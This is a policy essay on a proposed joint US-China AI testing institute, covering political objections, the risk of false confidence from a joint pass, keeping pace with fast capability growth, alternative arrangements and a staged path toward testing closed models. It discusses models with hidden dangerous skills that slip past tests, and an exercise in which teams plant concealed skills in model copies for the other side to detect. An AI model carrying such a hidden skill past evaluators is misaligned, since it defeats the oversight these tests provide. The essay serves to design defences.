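Sheehan proposes sharing a technique only if the gain in safety far exceeds the gain in ability. A method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody could calculate them reliably for a real technique before sharing it. If sharing a technique seems too dangerous, the two sides could discuss their general approach instead.

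Separate testing does not remove the problem, because governments that exchange test methods still share the material that worries RAND. A joint institute could instead run secret tasks in a secure enclave and release only the scores. If the US government thinks any exchange is too dangerous, it should object to both arrangements. But an institute is riskier in one way, because its staff see how the tasks work and may take that knowledge home.

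The US government also objects in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

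Supporters could reply that a body run mainly by two powers, with no authority over companies, is neither global nor a government. They could also quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in November that he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Still, China would have half the votes on the institute's main decisions, and officials told to reduce Chinese influence might not care much whether the institute counts as a global government.

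American sceptics also doubt China's motives. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing strongly prefers international arms control for AI while investing in military technology for purposes fundamentally opposed to American ones. Kimmel describes a related worry, that long negotiations suit a country that wants to keep things as they are, and notes that either government might want talks mainly for show.

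China worries that the United States will write the rules. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observed that the United States was shaping much of the new dialogue because China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for it. Kimmel adds that China may see ambitious agreements as a covert way to contain its rise, and does not want to accept transparency and restraint while it is behind.

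If the United States and China test separately, neither has to accept the other's terms. But if they exchange methods and American tests are more advanced, China could easily end up adopting them, making the exchange one-sided. A veto over a joint institute's test plans would give China more say than such an exchange.

A joint test would also force the two sides to define their terms, because testers have to decide which answers count as failures. Chinese and American officials both call for AI that is safe and controllable, but Kimmel warns that they can mean different things by this, such as protecting users or protecting a national industry from foreign threats. Diplomats can sign a statement that uses these words without resolving the difference.

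### What would a joint pass mean?

A pass from two rival powers would sound more reassuring than a pass from one, and people might trust it too much. Suppose 10% of the models that companies submit have a hidden dangerous skill, and the institute's tests catch 60% of these and never fail a harmless model. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, of which 60 fail and 40 pass along with the 900 harmless ones. The tests have cut the share of dangerous models from 10% of those submitted to about 4% of those that pass, but a minister who hears that Washington and Beijing have both cleared a model may think it carries no risk.

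Companies would have a strong incentive to encourage this impression, and a national regulator that still had doubts would find it harder to delay a release.

The institute could reduce the risk of false confidence by publishing the limits of its results alongside them and refusing to call any model safe, but it could not stop a company from advertising a model as "tested by the United States and China". National agencies can also create false confidence, and they have no rival involved who could point out what a test missed. On balance, this risk is a reason to limit what the institute says about a model. It would be a reason to have no institute only if the tests were so weak that a pass meant almost nothing.

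### Can an institute keep up?

The most serious practical objection is speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the "time horizon" of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By then, public models could manage software tasks of up to 27 hours.

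IIASA took six years to negotiate, which is time for 20 doublings at that rate, or a millionfold increase. The trend is unlikely to continue that steadily for six years, but negotiators who took that long would still be designing an institute for models they could not foresee. The Joint Verification Experiment took nine months, or two and a half doublings. On the same trend, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 150 hours, nearly four weeks of full-time work. Test tasks written at the start might well be too easy by the end.

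Once open, an institute would still have to work quickly. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted in November that Google had released four models in seven weeks. If a disputed result took 60 days to settle, Google could release about five more models at that pace. The institute could never examine every release in depth, so it would have to choose, perhaps testing the most capable model from each country twice a year and any other model that did unexpectedly well on a quick automatic test.

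National agencies have to keep up with the same large number of models, but they can change a test without asking a rival state. A joint institute can get some of that freedom if its board approves types of test in advance and lets the staff choose the tasks.

Supporters of the institute can also use this argument in its favour. If abilities grow this fast, a crisis may come before the two governments have agreed on how to investigate one. A small institute that opened next year would then be more useful than a perfect one still under negotiation.

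### Other arrangements

The rough times in this table assume that the governments and companies involved want to go ahead.

| Arrangement | Trust needed | Secrets exposed | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate testing, with methods exchanged | Little | Test methods | Weeks or months |
| China joins the allied network | Little, for public models | Shared tasks and logs | Months |
| Companies test each other's models | Some, between competitors | Few for products on sale; more if safeguards are off | Weeks or months |
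| Private evaluators | Trust in the evaluator | Whatever the developer shows | Already in use |
| Joint institute | A great deal, for secret models | Test tasks and models' weak points; weights if security fails | Perhaps one to six years |
| Inspectorate | A great deal, plus agreed limits | Where computing power is and how companies use it | Probably many years |
| Joint laboratory | More than any of the others | Training methods and finished models | Probably many years |

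Admitting China to the existing network would take few resources, and its members already know how to compare results. But China would be joining a network whose methods American officials helped to shape, and Washington would have to drop its policy of resisting Chinese influence in such bodies. China could more easily take part in a single exercise as a guest.

Companies could test each other's models without waiting for governments. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that early in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies work under American law, and the models were already on sale. If they could not complete a deal under those conditions, an American and a Chinese company would have much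 more trouble agreeing to test an unreleased model.

Competing companies have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look for them. They also have a reason to be lenient, because each knows the other will test its model next. Such tests could supplement an institute's work, but they would do little to reassure a government worried about a rival state's whole industry.

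Private evaluators are quicker to hire and usually have no competing model to sell, but each has to obey the law of the country where it works. Beijing would have trouble trusting an American evaluator that Washington could order to stop work, and Washington would have the same trouble with a Chinese one. The two governments could hire one from each country and have both run the same tests. They have plenty of contacts to build on. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between Chinese and Western experts.

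On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reported. Checking whether China had paused would be a job for an inspectorate. A testing institute could not do it, because testing a finished model does not reveal what a company is training elsewhere.

Daley describes how inspectors might detect violations. Both countries would have to declare any training run above an agreed amount of computing. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare companies' records with lists of their chips and ask for access if the figures did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

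Daley doubts that this would work well. Data about chips can show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, so a government that fears espionage will share less data. The other side is then less sure that its rival isn't cheating and asks for more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records.

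Scientists cannot settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. Timing also matters, because inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after the company has trained and copied the model are too late to prevent it.

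The most ambitious proposal is a joint laboratory. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the two governments to merge a leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investment into making it the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

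Goldstein and Salib reason that a race for military dominance is dangerous even for the leading country, because its rival may attack before it is too late. A promise to share models would not be enough, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep its best one. If the joint laboratory is always ahead of everyone else, neither country has a better model to hide.

The plan therefore works only while the laboratory is ahead of any national project. With AI abilities doubling every few months, a secret national project could overtake it between board meetings. Neither government could be sure that the other had no such project without something like Daley's inspectorate to check. The United States would also have to give China chips and know-how that it now works hard to withhold. A testing institute would require far less, and it would still have some value if one country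 pulled ahead.

### Starting small

The two governments can put off choosing between separate testing and a joint institute, because exchanging methods would be the natural first step towards joint work. *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (Society Speaks, 2026) starts from the premise that keeping options open for future engagement with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) proposes that the two countries first share reports of incidents and weaknesses, then hold joint exercises in which researchers probe models for possible misuse, with strict protection for companies' intellectual property. Brookings would put off red lines and limits on releases until experts had restored a minimum of trust.

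A path to an institute could have four steps.

To find out whether written methods are enough to build on, each side could write down everything needed to run one harmless test, including the instructions, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. The other side would then run it on a public model without further help. If the two sides' scores agree within a margin fixed in advance, the written methods are good enough. If not, the teams exchange logs and look for the cause, as the allied institutes did in 2024. A technical mistake would matter little, but a refusal to share the logs of a harmless test would be a bad sign, because later logs will be far more sensitive. The working group on testing proposed by the Center for American Progress could run this exercise. It should include people who can run the tests, since Asia Society warns that without capable agencies a leaders' agreement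 produces "a channel rather than a process".

**Joint tests of models with public weights.** The teams test one American and one Chinese model and publish the scores under the models' names, which the allied network avoided doing. They also test each other's ability to detect hidden skills. Each team prepares ten copies of a public model and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to hide a skill in it. The other team then tries to identify the copies that contain one. Someone who was only guessing would get at least nine right about 1% of the time, so a score of nine or ten would be good evidence that the method works. A low score would show that the teams are not ready for secret models, even if they work well together. If either government tried to suppress a bad result for its own country's model, that would be a reason to stop, because it will care more about the models tested at later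 steps.

**A small permanent staff** of about a dozen people moves to a neutral site and keeps testing public models. This step tests whether the two governments can cooperate more than it tests the science. It succeeds if the staff publishes results on time, including unwelcome ones, and keeps working through a dispute between the governments. A year without a dispute would show little about whether the staff can do that. If one government recalls its people at the first dispute, both lose a small office but no secrets, and they can go back to exchanging methods.

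Testing closed models should be the institute's last step, because it will probably have to shut down if it leaks a model or a dangerous method. It begins with a model that its developer has withdrawn from sale, and later asks for current ones. The best sign of success would be a company or government changing its plans because of a result, for example by adding a safeguard before release. If developers refuse to submit models, the institute can't expand its testing further but can continue its earlier work.

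If equipment works on public models, that is useful evidence it will work on secret ones. A government's good behaviour in early tests is less reliable evidence of how it will behave later, because a government that intends to cheat on an important test has every reason to be honest on unimportant ones.

Kimmel's small poll suggests that even the first steps might be hard. Seven former American officials with experience of talks with China and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety rated 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so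 the results are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

The first test could involve repairing open-source software, since both countries use it. Each team would give the same public model the same set of known flaws and count how many it fixed without breaking the program. The results would help defenders, but attackers could also exploit knowledge of flaws, so the teams should use flaws that programmers have already repaired.

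Taking the steps one after another at the usual pace of diplomacy would be too slow. If the first three took three months, six months and a year, the institute would reach its first closed model after 21 months, or nearly six doublings of METR's time horizon. The governments could save much of that time by negotiating the host agreement and the chip licences during the joint tests. They would waste some effort if the tests then failed, but far less than if they waited to negotiate everything during a crisis.
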